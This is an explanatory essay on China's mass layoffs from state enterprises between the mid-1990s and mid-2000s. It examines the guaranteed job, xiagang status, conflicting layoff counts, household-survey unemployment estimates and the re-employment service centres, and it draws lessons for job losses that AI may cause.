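# China's Mass State-Enterprise Layoffs and Their Lessons for Job Loss to AI

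## The guaranteed job and the decision to end it, up to 1997

Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, state and collective enterprises in China's cities laid off roughly thirty million workers, most of whom had expected to keep their jobs until they retired. People now compare those layoffs to the job losses that artificial intelligence may cause. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, a 2026 essay, traces China's current rush to adopt AI to the fear the layoffs left behind. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan argues that officials who are now about sixty drew a calmer lesson from those decades, that displacement mostly sorts itself out as long as the economy keeps growing.

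### The work unit

Under central planning, the state assigned urban workers to an employer, called a *danwei* or work unit, which kept them for life. People called such a job an "iron rice bowl". State enterprises employed more than 60 per cent of the urban workforce until the early 1990s, according to *Reluctant Entrepreneurs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of the firms that people founded after the layoffs.

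A work unit supplied housing, medical care, pensions, childcare and entertainment as well as wages, and colleagues were also neighbours. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes people who were born in the unit's clinic, attended its school, worked in its workshops, went on dates it organised and lived in flats it owned.

*Employees' Property Rights in China's State-Owned Enterprise Reorganization* (Tao, 1999) describes the doctrine behind the guaranteed job. According to Marxist economics, workers create more value than they get back in wages, and in a capitalist economy the capitalist keeps the difference. To explain why a socialist state could also keep the difference without exploiting its workers, some Chinese economists described each worker as a co-owner of the country's productive assets who had a right to a job as a member of the working class. Following the same thinking, the state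 set a single national wage scale and used profits from successful enterprises to pay the staff of failing ones, so an enterprise could lose money for years without affecting its workers' pay. When the state began to cut staff, some protesters used the doctrine to claim a share of the property.

Dismissal was so serious because workers received their benefits only through their employer. Gu (2003), in *Labour Market Insecurities in China*, a paper for the International Labour Office, contrasts this with other socialist countries, where state agencies mostly ran social security and a pension did not depend on working for a particular factory. Chinese workers who left their employer risked losing both their pension and their health care, and the new private firms that might have hired them mostly offered neither. When the official trade union federation asked 53,561 employees in autumn 1997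 which of five kinds of labour insurance mattered most to them, 70.9 per cent chose the old-age pension and 22.1 per cent health care.

Housing was a third tie between workers and their enterprise. Sheehan, Morris and Hassard (2000), in *Redundancies in Chinese State Enterprises*, interviewed 28 directors and senior managers at eight large metal producers between 1995 and 1997. They found that a couple could keep the enterprise's flat if one partner stayed in the enterprise while the other looked for work outside. The government planned to transfer the enterprises' schools and hospitals to local authorities, with three years of transitional money, but most of the eight firms had only discussed it. Workers who left therefore lost the enterprise's welfare before a replacement existed.

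### Fixed workers, contract workers and surplus workers

The government first broke with the guaranteed job in law in 1986, when it introduced labour contracts in state enterprises for new recruits only. Existing workers became "fixed employees". Gu explains that an enterprise could not dismiss fixed employees unless they had committed a crime, even in a downturn or when it was short of money. A contract worker, by contrast, became unemployed if the enterprise did not renew the contract when it ran out.

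The government extended the contract system to all employees from 1992, but fewer than 20 per cent of state-enterprise staff had a contract in 1992 and 1993, according to figures that Sheehan and colleagues cite. When contracts expired, some of the large enterprises in their interviews gave the posts to permanent workers who were no longer needed elsewhere. Tao reports that in 1996 permanent workers had to sign contracts "without duration", a phrase that lawyers could read as a promise of permanent employment or as no promise at all.

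The permanent workforce was also much larger than the work required. Economists call it hidden unemployment when people have paid jobs but too little to do. In China it came from a full-employment policy, under which planners sent workers to enterprises whether or not the enterprises needed them.

Estimates of the number of surplus workers varied widely. Chinese economists whom Gu cites estimated at least 15 million in the mid-1990s, about a third of state-enterprise employment. In May 1997 the State Commission for Economic Restructuring, a government body, put the number at 54 million, close to half the state workforce, and predicted that 15 to 20 million of them would lose their jobs by 2000. *Labour Market Aspects of State Enterprise Reform in China*, an OECD paper, puts the surplus at 20 to 25 per cent of employment in state industry. The first estimate implies a total workforce of about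 45 million and the second implies more than twice that, so the first must leave out a large part of the state sector. The standard also varied, since analysts could define surplus staff as those beyond what an enterprise needed for maximum profit, for full capacity or for its usual output.

The World Bank surveyed managers at 142 state enterprises about staffing in the first quarter of 1994. By the managers' account, only 12 per cent of enterprises had about the right number of staff and 3.4 per cent had too few. The rest had too many: 24.6 per cent were 5 to 10 per cent above the best level, 26.8 per cent were 10 to 20 per cent above it, 16.2 per cent were 20 to 30 per cent above it and 17 per cent were more than 30 per cent above it. Taking the middle of each band, and assuming 40 per cent for the top one, the average enterprise had around 16 per cent more staff than it needed, well below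 the economists' figure of a third. But the survey gave small and large enterprises equal weight, and the largest seem to have had proportionally more surplus staff. The eight metal producers, which employed from 20,000 to more than 200,000 people each, planned to cut their core workforces by 15 to 50 per cent between 1996 and 2000.

Many large state enterprises started by moving workers to other parts of the group. One director told Sheehan and colleagues that 120,000 people had once worked on the main production line and that the company had since shifted 70,000 of them to service subsidiaries. These enterprises opened shops, hotels, restaurants and travel agencies, often with no connection to steel. This kept people employed for a while, but the markets for these services filled up because other state enterprises were doing the same.

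### Losses, competition and the banks

The state could afford this overstaffing while its enterprises had little competition. In the 1980s non-state firms, especially those run by townships and villages, began to undercut state prices. State enterprises produced 77.6 per cent of China's gross industrial output in 1978 and 25.5 per cent in 1997, according to Graham's *State-Owned Enterprise Reform in China to 1994* (2002). Gu takes the financial figures below from the official finance yearbook.

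| Year | State industrial enterprises in deficit (%) | Total losses (billion yuan) | Losses as % of net profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10.7 | 7.13 | 10.2 |
| 1990 | 30.3 | 27.88 | 110.2 |
| 1992 | 22.7 | 30.01 | 96.4 |
| 1994 | 32.6 | 27.38 | 38.8 |
| 1996 | 37.5 | 50.14 | 136.1 |
| 1997 | 43.9 | 60.72 | 205.3 |
| 1998 | 47.4 | 85.02 | 248.2 |

The share of state enterprises in deficit almost tripled in two years, fell slightly by 1992, and then rose every year to 1998. These are reported deficits, and the true share may have been higher. The South China Morning Post writes that fewer than a third of state enterprises made a profit in the late 1990s, which fits the official count only if many firms reported breaking even. In Zhucheng, a city in Shandong province, 103 of 150 state enterprises were already losing money at the end of 1992, and their combined losses equalled eighteen months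 of the city government's revenue, according to China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group in Hong Kong.

State banks covered much of the gap by lending to firms that could not repay. The World Bank's *Bankruptcy of State Enterprises in China* (2000) reported that by 2000 many state enterprises were loss-making or non-viable and a large number had long been in default. According to *Economic Restructuring and Retirement in Urban China* (Giles 2009), the government finally moved ahead with large-scale restructuring because the solvency of the banking system was under threat.

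An ordinary market economy would have closed many of these firms. China had had a bankruptcy law since 1986, but *Why We Cannot Count the Unemployed?* (Solinger, 2001) shows that officials held back from using it because workers and pensioners had the first claim on a bankrupt enterprise's assets, so each bankruptcy forced banks to write off more of their loans. Bankruptcy also gave people a claim on unemployment insurance, which firms in real distress could not fund. The most desperate enterprises therefore often could not get permission to go bankrupt. A *People's Daily* article in December 1996 likewise argued that only cities with a sound social security system should apply the bankruptcy law to state industry.

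### The decisions of 1992 to 1997

Reform of the state sector slowed after 1988 because leaders worried about unemployment, prices and unrest. Deng Xiaoping restarted it with a tour of southern China in early 1992. That July the government issued the Regulations on Transforming the Operational Mechanism of State-owned Industrial Enterprises. According to China Labour Bulletin, the regulations allowed failing enterprises to reorganise completely and the state to lease or sell some of them. In the same year managers gained the legal right to dismiss workers, as part of a wider set of management powers.

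Managers rarely used it against permanent staff. In November 1994, the Ministry of Labour issued rules allowing an enterprise in economic difficulty to cut its workforce if it offered compensation to everyone it dismissed and reported its plan to both the local labour bureau and the trade union or employees' congress. The Labour Law, in force from January 1995, made contracts the general rule. Even so, Gu finds that fixed employees rarely became formally unemployed in the 1990s.

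According to Giles, the sale of small and medium-sized firms began in 1994. In 1995 the central government decided to keep between 500 and 1,000 large enterprises and to lease or sell the smaller ones. In 1996 and 1997, government departments announced targets for cutting one million jobs in mining, 1.2 million in textiles, 700,000 in steel, 600,000 in shipbuilding and two million in engineering.

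All of this was under way when Jiang Zemin, the party's general secretary, addressed the Fifteenth Party Congress in September 1997. His report produced two slogans, "grasp the large, let go of the small" and "cut staff to raise efficiency". The official English text, in *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin*, is blander. In it, Jiang speaks of "managing large enterprises well and relaxing our control over small ones" and lists mergers, standardised bankruptcy procedures and downsizing among the measures to encourage. He called lay-offs "hard to avoid" and conceded "temporary difficulties for a portion of the workforce", but set these against the long-term interests of the working class. He promised training, new job openings and a social security system, and told workers they would have to change their ideas about employment. The Independent reported the next day that no Chinese Communist leader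 had called on factories to downsize before.

Many observers treat the congress as the moment when state firms first had to behave like businesses, a reading that Hurst calls facile in *Xiagang*, his essay on the congress. Enterprises in the north-east, China's old centre of heavy industry, had been shedding workers informally since the 1980s and hiding it in their reports, and the policy towards small firms predated the speech. On Hurst's account, the congress brought concealed layoffs into the open and ordered new ones. Enterprises then received quotas for the percentage of staff to lay off, and some of the healthier ones, in cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing, dismissed people they needed. His evidence on quotas matters for any comparison with a technology shock, because workers in those cities were laid off on political instruction before competition had forced their employers to cut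 jobs.

### What xiagang meant

The layoffs used a status called *xiagang*, literally "stepping down from the post". Solinger gives three official conditions for it. The person must have started in a permanent state job before the contract system of 1986, or hold an unexpired contract. The enterprise must have let the person go because of its own business difficulties, without ending the employment relationship. The person must not have found other work. Someone who met all three conditions could receive a laid-off certificate, which gave access to a basic living allowance, insurance contributions and help finding work through a re-employment service centre.

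The "unemployed" were legally separate from laid-off workers. Officially, they were people whose enterprise had gone bankrupt, so they had no remaining tie to an employer. The registered unemployment rate counted only those who had signed on at a labour office. Gu also counts contract workers whose terms had lapsed as unemployed. Officials did not define laid-off workers consistently. The strict definition covered only state employees, but the labour yearbook for 1998 also lists 2.5 million laid-off workers from collective enterprises.

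Some people who had in practice lost their jobs were also never given laid-off status. Enterprises put some on "long holidays". With others they agreed that "neither party looks for the other", which meant the worker earned a living elsewhere while the enterprise kept the worker's name on its books. Solinger interviewed a taxi driver in Wuhan who was paying his old enterprise 150 yuan a month to hold his place. He would have preferred laid-off status, but the enterprise refused because it would then have owed him the allowance.

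The status let the state cut payrolls without adding to official unemployment. The word "unemployed" was so charged that in the 1980s, Hurst notes, most officials and managers did all they could to avoid applying it to anyone. Laid-off workers were not counted in the registered unemployment rate, which remained below 3 per cent throughout the 1990s. The government also feared unrest, and enterprises had the first responsibility for workers who still belonged to them, at least on paper.

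Managers had their own reasons to avoid outright dismissals. They ran the enterprises on behalf of the state, which owned them, and gained little personally from a confrontation on the shop floor. Several told Sheehan and colleagues that compulsion was a last resort. They often said that one must dig the channel before the water comes, meaning that places for surplus workers should be ready before anyone needed them. A lay-off also postponed the compensation that the 1994 rules required for an outright dismissal, although the enterprise still had to find money for the laid-off worker's welfare.

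Most workers also preferred it to losing the job outright. In a national sample survey from 1997, 63.5 per cent of laid-off workers were waiting at home for the government or their old enterprise to give them a job, 25 per cent were looking for work and 11.5 per cent had chosen self-employment. Officials and newspapers blamed an outdated mentality, but Gu argues that the workers were judging their interests correctly, and his evidence is fairly strong. Labour specialists attached to the labour ministry surveyed 812 laid-off workers in 20 cities, and 74 per cent of those who did not want to leave their unit gave the fear of losing pension and health insurance as the main reason. A private-sector job with a higher wage but no pension may be worse than a nominal tie that carries one.

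### Whether the delay softened the shock

China waited almost two decades after the start of reform before making large cuts to its state workforce, whereas in Eastern Europe and Russia open unemployment rose early in the transition. Giles judges that the late start "appears rational ex post". The extra years made it easier to move older and less skilled workers into early retirement. Young people who entered the labour market from 1992 knew not to count on a state job. The government could change pensions, housing and health insurance in stages. He grants that the delay put heavy strain on the banks, which kept lending to large state firms in the meantime.

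Opper (1997), writing before the largest cuts, argued instead that employment policy had put far too much weight on its social functions and too little on efficiency, and that this may have delayed restructuring. The deficit figures support her argument at least on cost, since the annual losses of state industry were more than eight times as large in 1997 as in 1988.

Giles's view is a judgement in hindsight, and he does not estimate what an earlier start would have done. It seems most convincing for cities where private employers were growing, since waiting there meant that more jobs existed when the layoffs came. It fits the north-east badly because, by Hurst's account, perhaps millions of workers there had already lost their jobs and incomes by the end of the 1980s, when the law had no category for them and so provided no benefits. Nor did the state use the delay to let its workforce shrink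 through retirement; by Giles's own figures, state-sector employment kept growing until 1996.

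## How many lost their jobs, who they were and where they lived

Officials and researchers put the number of jobs lost at anywhere from about 24 million to more than 70 million, mostly because they counted different groups of workers over different years.

### Why the totals differ

The lowest total in common use, about 24 million, comes from *China's social security white paper* (2004), a government policy paper published by Xinhua. It covers only people from state enterprises who registered at a re-employment service centre between 1998 and 2003. Five months earlier, in Xinhua's *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004), the government had reported that state enterprises laid off 28.18 million people in the same six years. Some of the additional four million probably never entered a centre. Solinger cites Chinese research showing that some workers refused to join one and some enterprises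 could not pay for one.

Both totals leave out collective enterprises and everyone who lost a job before 1998. With collective workers included, China Labour Bulletin puts the total at 30 million for 1998 to 2004. Researchers who start earlier get higher numbers for the state sector alone. Feng, Hu and Moffitt's *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China* (2015) cites an estimate of 34 million between 1995 and 2001, and Hurst's *The Chinese Worker after Socialism* gives a figure of 35 million. The usual figure of roughly thirty million is a reasonable middle estimate, not an actual count.

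Counting lost jobs instead of laid-off people gives a much larger number. Employment in state and urban collective enterprises fell from 145 million in 1994 to 72 million in 2006, according to World Bank research cited in *China's Old Working Class* (2022), an essay on urban poverty. The essay uses this fall of 73 million as the highest estimate of how many workers lost their posts, but it includes jobs that disappeared without layoffs. When a worker retired and the enterprise hired no successor, the total fell by one. When the state sold a factory or turned it into a company with mixed ownership, the whole staff could drop out of the state total while keeping their jobs. This must have happened often, because by the end of 2001 the state had sold, leased, merged, converted or bankrupted 86 per cent of its firms. State employment alone fell by 34.7 million between 1990 and 2003, according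 to the employment white paper that Xinhua published. That is close to Hurst's total, but the two figures measure different things.

### Counting the same person twice

The official figures count laid-off workers in two ways that are easy to confuse. A year's new layoffs are the people who entered laid-off status during that year, while the year-end number includes everyone who still had that status in December, whenever they entered it. Gu compiled the year-end numbers below from the labour yearbooks, with rough estimates for 1993 and 1994.

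| Year | Registered unemployed (million) | Official rate (%) | Laid off at year end (million) | Rate with laid-off workers added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 4.20 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.99 |
| 1994 | 4.76 | 2.52 | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| 1995 | 5.20 | 2.65 | 5.64 | 5.52 |
| 1996 | 5.53 | 2.72 | 8.15 | 6.73 |
| 1997 | 5.70 | 2.74 | 12.74 | 8.86 |
| 1998 | 5.71 | 2.69 | 8.77 | 6.81 |
| 1999 | 5.75 | 2.66 | 9.37 | 6.99 |

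The yearly counts of laid-off workers add up to almost 52 million, but that total includes some people more than once. Someone who lost a post in 1995 and was still on the books at the end of 1998 is counted four times.

Officials made a similar mistake. In 2000 an official journal added 12.54 million laid-off workers for 1998 to 11.74 million for 1999 and reported a total of 24.28 million. Solinger found this puzzling, because the same article put new layoffs at only 5.62 million in 1998 and 5.64 million in 1999. The numbers make sense if 12.54 million and 11.74 million include everyone who had laid-off status at any time in the year. In that case 6.10 million of the 1999 group (11.74 million minus 5.64 million) had carried over from 1998, and the journal counted them twice. The number of different people would be about 18.2 million. Solinger also quotes an official figure of 6.1 million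 for 1998, which supports this reading.

Carry-over may also partly explain why two totals disagree. China Labour Bulletin added up the labour ministry's yearly new layoffs from state enterprises and got 21 million for 1994 to 2005, fewer than the government's 28.18 million for a period half as long. If the government included people who were already laid off when 1998 began, the gap would narrow, though it probably wouldn't close.

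### Why the official unemployment rate barely moved

In 1997 the registered unemployment rate was 2.74 per cent, or 5.70 million people out of an urban labour force of about 208 million. Adding the 12.74 million laid-off workers brings the total to 18.44 million and the rate to almost 9 per cent. Many writers made this calculation, but it omits laid-off workers from collectives, because the 12.74 million covers only state enterprises. It also overcounts the unemployed by including "diverted" workers, whose enterprises had found them another assignment, and people who earned money elsewhere without registering the work.

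Gu cites another official figure, that 2.84 million women laid off from state enterprises had no new job at the end of 1997, making up 44.8 per cent of all such workers. The total was therefore about 6.3 million, half of the 12.74 million, and using it lowers the rate to 5.8 per cent. The Chinese economist Hu Angang, whom Solinger cites, put the 1997 rate at 5.7 to 7 per cent. So nine per cent was probably too high for that year, but the official rate was too low by at least half.

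The official unemployment rate fell slightly between 1997 and 1999, while millions of workers were losing their jobs. The main reason is that it left out laid-off workers, as the labour minister, Zhang Zuoji, confirmed to Voice of America in 2002, according to China Labour Bulletin. Many others had no reason to register at a labour office, because unemployment benefits were very low, or were not allowed to, because their household registration was in a village or another city. In Wuhan, a trade union official told Solinger that workers did not count as unemployed if their enterprise had never paid into the city's unemployment fund. Workers whose factory had stopped production without a formal bankruptcy did not count either.

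The registered unemployment rate rose later, partly because the government changed how it classified people who lost state jobs. From 2001 state enterprises in principle stopped sending people to the centres and ended their contracts instead, which made them eligible for unemployment insurance. Registered unemployment reached 4.3 per cent, or eight million people, at the end of 2003. Meanwhile the number of people classed as laid-off fell quickly. Xie (2003), of the State Council's research centre, counted 4.1 million from state enterprises who had no new job at the end of 2002. The number fell to 1.53 million at the end of 2004, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué on Labor and Social Security in 2004*, and to 610,000 at the end of 2005, according to Yang (2025), in *Urban–rural social security, adult children's layoffs and older parents' health*. Much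 of that fall must be due to the change in classification, since most people who lost state jobs after 2001 were never classed as laid-off.

Solinger argued in 2001 that nobody, including the central government, knew how many workers had lost their posts, and that no statistical method applied to official data could find out. She attributed this partly to the narrow definitions and partly to the way officials gathered the numbers. Enterprises reported their own layoffs to the local labour bureau and received subsidies according to the number, so some places inflated their figures to get more money. Enterprises that could not pay their own share of the allowance had no reason to report anyone. Figures on new jobs were also unreliable. A union official in Wuhan admitted that his office counted filled posts rather than people, so a worker who held several short jobs in a year could be counted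 more than once. This is a reason to doubt the government's claim that nearly 19 million of the 24 million workers at the centres found new work.

The contradictions she collected are hard to explain away. In December 1997 the state news agency reported that state firms had laid off 25 million workers, but an official figure two months later was 12 million. Her case is strongest against the running totals of layoffs, which no later research has properly recalculated. It is weaker against estimates of how many people were out of work at a given time, because researchers could make those by surveying households.

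### What the household surveys found

In *What is China's True Unemployment Rate?*, Giles, Park and Zhang (2005) used a survey of residents in Fuzhou, Shanghai, Shenyang, Wuhan and Xi'an that also asked people to recall their work since 1996. Using an internationally comparable definition, they found that unemployment among the five cities' permanent residents was 14.0 per cent in 2002. They combined the survey with the 2000 census to estimate that the national rate among permanent urban residents rose from 6.1 per cent in January 1996 to 11.1 per cent in September 2002. With migrants included, it rose from 4.0 to 7.3 per cent. The weaknesses of the national estimates are that they rely on people's memories and extrapolate from five large cities.

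Feng and colleagues used national data from the Urban Household Survey, which the National Bureau of Statistics runs in every province, and covered each year from 1988 to 2009. The survey puts each person in one of fifteen categories, such as state employee, retired, keeping house or waiting for a job, and the researchers sorted these into employed, unemployed and outside the labour force. They looked at men aged 16 to 60 and women aged 16 to 55 with local urban registration. The survey probably included too many state-enterprise households before 2002, so they reweighted it to match the census. The first two columns below come from Feng, Hu and Moffitt's 2017 revision of the results. The last column is the product of those two and shows how many people of working age had a job.

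| Period | Unemployment rate (%) | Share of working-age people in the labour force (%) | Share of working-age people with a job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1995 | 3.7 | 82.2 | 79.2 |
| 1995–2002 | 6.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| 2002–2009 | 9.5 | 74.2 | 67.2 |

The official unemployment rate averaged 2.5 per cent in the first period and 4.2 per cent in the last. In the survey, the share of people with a job fell by 12 percentage points, but unemployment accounted for only about four of those points. The other eight were people who had stopped looking for work or never started. Even an accurate unemployment rate leaves these people out, and it would also leave out workers who lost a job to AI and gave up looking for another.

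The layoffs do not account for all of the fall in labour force participation. The young left the labour force in especially large numbers, and some of them were studying for longer because China greatly expanded university places from 1999. Estimates from other data also show a decline, though not necessarily one of the same size. In the five cities, the share of working-age people in the labour force fell from 83.3 per cent in 1996 to 74.4 per cent in 2001.

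The levels are less certain than the trend. The 2015 draft put average unemployment from 2002 to 2009 at 10.9 per cent, and the revision cut that to 9.5. In the draft, the rate jumped from 8.8 per cent in 2001 to 11.4 per cent in 2002, when the survey grew from 36,529 people to 92,337 under a new sample design, so part of the jump may come from the change in the survey. But both research teams, using different data, found that unemployment rose by about four and a half points between the mid-1990s and 2001. That is good evidence that the official rate, which went up by about one point, understated the rise.

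### Who lost their jobs

Most laid-off workers were middle-aged and had little schooling. Of the 8.77 million at the end of 1998, two-thirds were over 35 and nearly a quarter were over 46, according to Gu. About 57 per cent had not gone beyond junior middle school, and 7 per cent had been to college. The age pattern is partly due to the definition of "laid-off", which mainly covered people who had started a permanent job before 1986.

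Unemployment in the household survey was higher among younger people. Among those without a college education, it averaged 18.3 per cent for women under 40, 14.5 per cent for men under 40 and 9.9 per cent for women of 40 and over in 2002 to 2009, according to Feng and colleagues. For older college graduates of either sex it was below 2 per cent. Older workers who lost their jobs could retire early or stop looking for work. Young people with little schooling still needed work, but the state enterprises that might once have hired them were cutting staff, and rural migrants were competing for the jobs that remained.

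Researchers disagree about whether enterprises laid off women more often than men. The trade union federation's women's section ran sample surveys in several places and found that women made up about 60 per cent of laid-off workers in 1993 and 55.6 per cent in 1995. In national figures for 1997 and 1998, the share was 44.8 per cent. Gu calculated a jobless rate for 1998, including laid-off workers, of 12.91 per cent for women and 6.81 per cent for everyone. The two rates are not comparable because he divided the number of jobless women by the number of workers in a much narrower group than he used for the overall rate, which makes the women's rate look higher than it was.

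Women made up 44.8 per cent of laid-off workers, so if they held a smaller share of the jobs in the same enterprises, they were laid off at a higher rate than men. Women probably were laid off at a higher rate, though no national figure proves it. The Institute of Development Studies' *Unemployment, Poverty and Gender in Urban China* (2000), a study of three cities, refers to significant evidence that women and people over forty were more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones. In the household survey, unemployment also rose more among women, but slower rehiring could also explain that.

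### Where they lived

Layoffs were worst in provinces that depended on old state industries. Gu divides the number of laid-off workers in each province by its total employment to get a layoff rate. The five highest rates in 1998 were these:

| Province | Laid-off workers (thousand) | Layoff rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liaoning | 1,035 | 11.70 |
| Heilongjiang | 831 | 10.15 |
| Jilin | 498 | 9.75 |
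| Hunan | 687 | 9.65 |
| Shaanxi | 416 | 9.32 |

The economies of the three north-eastern provinces, Liaoning, Heilongjiang and Jilin, grew more slowly than the national average for most of the 1990s, so fewer new jobs appeared as old ones were lost. Between 1995 and 2002 the region lost 7.3 million state jobs, or 42 per cent of the 1995 total, according to Feng and colleagues. Provinces on the south coast, where the private sector was larger, had much less trouble.

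Of the workers laid off from state enterprises at the end of 1998, 47.7 per cent came from manufacturing, 18.2 per cent from shops and catering, and 12.6 per cent from mining. About 70 per cent of laid-off state workers came from enterprises that were losing money. The rest came from enterprises that reported no loss, which fits Hurst's account of healthy firms cutting staff to meet a quota.

Unemployment rose about as fast in some other regions as in the north-east. In the household survey, it rose between 1995 and 2002 by 1.3 percentage points a year in the south-central provinces, 1.2 in the north-east and 1.1 in the south-west. The south-central provinces include Hubei and Hunan as well as prosperous Guangdong.

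## Re-employment service centres and retraining, 1994 to 2005

In 1994 the Ministry of Labour started the Re-employment Project in 30 cities to help laid-off workers find new jobs, and in 1995 it extended the project to every city. Shanghai introduced re-employment service centres in 1996, which took over responsibility for laid-off workers from their enterprises for a limited time. The central government ordered state enterprises to set up such centres in 1998 and began closing them a few years later.

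### Subsidies before the centres

Under the project, according to Gu, local governments paid employers who took on laid-off workers and helped people who wanted to start a business. Employers could also try out a laid-off worker for three to six months without signing a contract. Enterprises and trade unions ran training courses, and enterprises opened labour-intensive offshoots to take in surplus staff.

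Cities paid for this mainly from their unemployment insurance funds, which held a total of 8.6 billion yuan at the end of 1996. The money had built up since 1986 because few people counted as unemployed and the rules for claiming were strict. Funds meant for the unemployed went to people who, on paper, still had an employer. Each city ran its own fund, and long spells without work could drain it. In Gu's view, this gave some cities a reason to look for ways to shorten those spells.

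The project also offered tax breaks, but many were worth little. *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat*, Solinger's 2002 article based on talks with about sixty laid-off workers in Wuhan and on Chinese labour journals, cites the trade union in Anhui province on the reasons. An enterprise could get three years of income tax relief if laid-off workers made up more than 60 per cent of its staff, but the union said that no firm with so many of them could break even, so there would be no profit to tax. Street traders paid no tax on monthly sales below 400 yuan, but sales at that level would have left a profit of about 50 yuan. The tax breaks also rewarded employers for hiring laid-off workers but not for keeping them, so some firms hired people, took the relief and dismissed them within months.

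### How trusteeship worked in Shanghai

Shanghai's enterprises laid off 1.09 million people between 1992 and 1996, and by the city's count 82 per cent of them had new work by the end of 1996. The city's re-employment service centres were a way of closing factories as well as finding people jobs. The State Economic and Trade Commission's *Investigative Report on Shanghai's Experiences* (1997), which the central government sent to every province as a model, looked at two large state holding companies, one in textiles and one in instruments and electronics. Neither let any enterprise go bankrupt in 1995, because they had nowhere to put the staff. Each opened a centre in mid-1996, and within half a year 17 of their enterprises, with almost 10,000 active workers and 13,000 pensioners, had gone bankrupt and closed.

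The arrangement between the worker, the enterprise and the centre was called trusteeship. It worked as follows:

1. The enterprise applied to the centre for its industry. The city let workers in by stages, according to how many it thought the local economy could absorb.
2. If the centre approved the application, it signed a trusteeship agreement with the enterprise.
3. Each worker who accepted trusteeship signed a contract with both the enterprise and the centre. This suspended the old labour contract. The enterprise remained the employer in name but no longer owed the worker wages, welfare or a new post.
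4. The centre paid the worker a basic living allowance, covered everyday medical costs and paid pension and medical insurance contributions.
5. The centre offered training and vacancies. It could also pay a fee to an employer who hired the worker, or a lump sum to a worker who found a job alone.
6. The tie to the old enterprise ended when the worker took a new job or retired. Anyone still at the centre when the term ran out became unemployed.

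Gu and Solinger both give the term as three years. According to the Commission's earlier report, the term was at most two years, and the monthly payment fell in the second year to 82 per cent of the first year's. The city may therefore have lengthened the term later. A centre also kept its full funding when a worker left early. Both the worker and the centre therefore gained from a quick exit, whether or not the worker had found a good job.

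The city government, the enterprises with their holding companies, and "society" shared the cost of supporting laid-off local workers. The "society" share included a fee on employers who used workers from outside Shanghai.

Retraining in Shanghai was short and practical. *The Management of Human Resources in Shanghai* (Lee and Warner, 2004) draws on more than fifty interviews with officials, managers, union representatives and workers. Domestic helpers trained for three weeks, six hours a day, while cooks and technicians trained for half a year, three days a week. Each week the local newspapers listed the ten jobs in greatest demand, and the city ran courses for the top four. Certified laid-off workers paid nothing. The head of one training centre said that courses could raise the placement rate for domestic helpers from under 30 per cent to as much as 70 per cent. These are the manager's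 own figures, and people who signed up for a course may have been easier to place anyway.

The city also created jobs directly. Its labour bureau reported more than 20,000 new posts in public hygiene, security, environmental protection and maintenance. The officially run Baibang Community Service Company matched laid-off workers with households that wanted childcare, cleaning or cooked meals, and claimed to have found work for over 200,000 people by June 1999. Lee and Warner could not check either number.

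### What happened to the first 115,000

By the end of 1996, 84,210 workers from 131 enterprises had entered the textile centre, and 31,740 workers from 114 enterprises had entered the instruments centre. Gu reports that 53 per cent of the textile workers and 57 per cent of the instrument workers had already left the centres, most because they had found new jobs and a minority because they had retired early.

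The Commission's report gives a breakdown, in round numbers, that makes this look less impressive.

| Situation at the end of 1996 | Workers |
|---|---|
| Still at a centre | 53,000 |
| Retired early | 22,000 |
| Ended trusteeship but kept their social insurance tie | 14,000 |
| Hired out to other employers, or in informal work | 12,000 |
| Found a job themselves and ended the old employment tie | 10,000 |

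These figures add up to 111,000, but the report gives the intake as 115,000. Its total of 58,000 exits is also about 5,000 lower than Gu's. Early retirement was still clearly the most common way out, at 38 per cent of exits. Only 17 per cent of those who left had found a job on their own and cut the tie to their old enterprise. On these figures, Gu's statement that most people found work is true only if at least half of the 14,000 who kept their insurance tie were working, and the report does not say whether they were.

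Officials in Shanghai openly treated people differently by age, which they summed up as "old measures for the old". The centres let older and sick workers retire, hired out those who had great difficulty finding work while keeping up their insurance, and expected contract workers taken on after 1984 to retrain and look for a job on the open market.

### Why other cities could not copy it

In August 1997 the central government told other cities to learn from Shanghai, but most lacked its advantages. Shanghai had grown faster than the country as a whole for about a decade, and by 2002 its private firms employed 2.3 million people, about a third of the city's workers. Lee and Warner found that a much higher share of laid-off workers got new jobs in Shanghai than nationally, and they credit the city's growth for much of this. In a companion article, *The Shanghai Re-employment Model* (2004),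 they judge that copying the model elsewhere had mixed results.

Shanghai could also choose how many workers to admit. Solinger reports in *Clashes Between Reform and Opening*, a comparison of three cities in 1998, that Guangzhou's authorities similarly believed they could hold layoffs to the number the city could absorb. Officially, Guangzhou's enterprises had laid off 2.67 per cent of their staff, against 8.18 per cent nationally. A city whose main employers were all failing at once could not spread out its layoffs this way.

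Workers also had reason to be wary. Joining a centre meant accepting a date on which their tie to a state employer would end, and in cities with few jobs they had little prospect of replacing it. Gu writes that some laid-off workers refused to join and that some sued their enterprises for breaking contracts that promised indefinite employment.

Solinger cites a statistical study by William Hurst, who used official data for 1997, before the central government made the centres compulsory. He found that the more laid-off workers a province had, the smaller the share of them who entered a centre.

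### The national order of June 1998

In June 1998 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly ordered state enterprises to set up centres for their laid-off workers. By then the two bodies issued joint orders only on matters they considered extremely important. In August five government departments and the trade union federation issued detailed regulations.

Laid-off workers now had to enter a centre. Anyone who declined without a good reason lost the basic living allowance and every other service it provided. Each local government set the term at two or three years. Workers still without a job at the end had to end their employment relationship with their enterprise and become officially unemployed, which entitled them to unemployment benefit. The same rule applied to anyone who turned down two job offers from the centre.

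Shanghai had put its centres in holding companies that each covered a whole industry, so stronger enterprises could help support weaker ones. The new national rules made each enterprise responsible for its own laid-off workers, although some trades, such as textiles in Wuhan, still ran a joint centre. Since most laid-off state workers came from loss-making enterprises, the heaviest burden fell on the enterprises least able to fund it.

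The government tried to address this with a "three-three principle". Local governments, enterprises and other social sources, including the unemployment insurance funds, would each pay about a third, and the central government would help areas that could not afford their share. In the official figures for 1998, state subsidies made up 52 per cent of the money raised, enterprises contributed 30 per cent and other sources 18 per cent. By these figures, enterprises paid close to their third, but other sources paid little more than half of theirs, and the state covered the gap.

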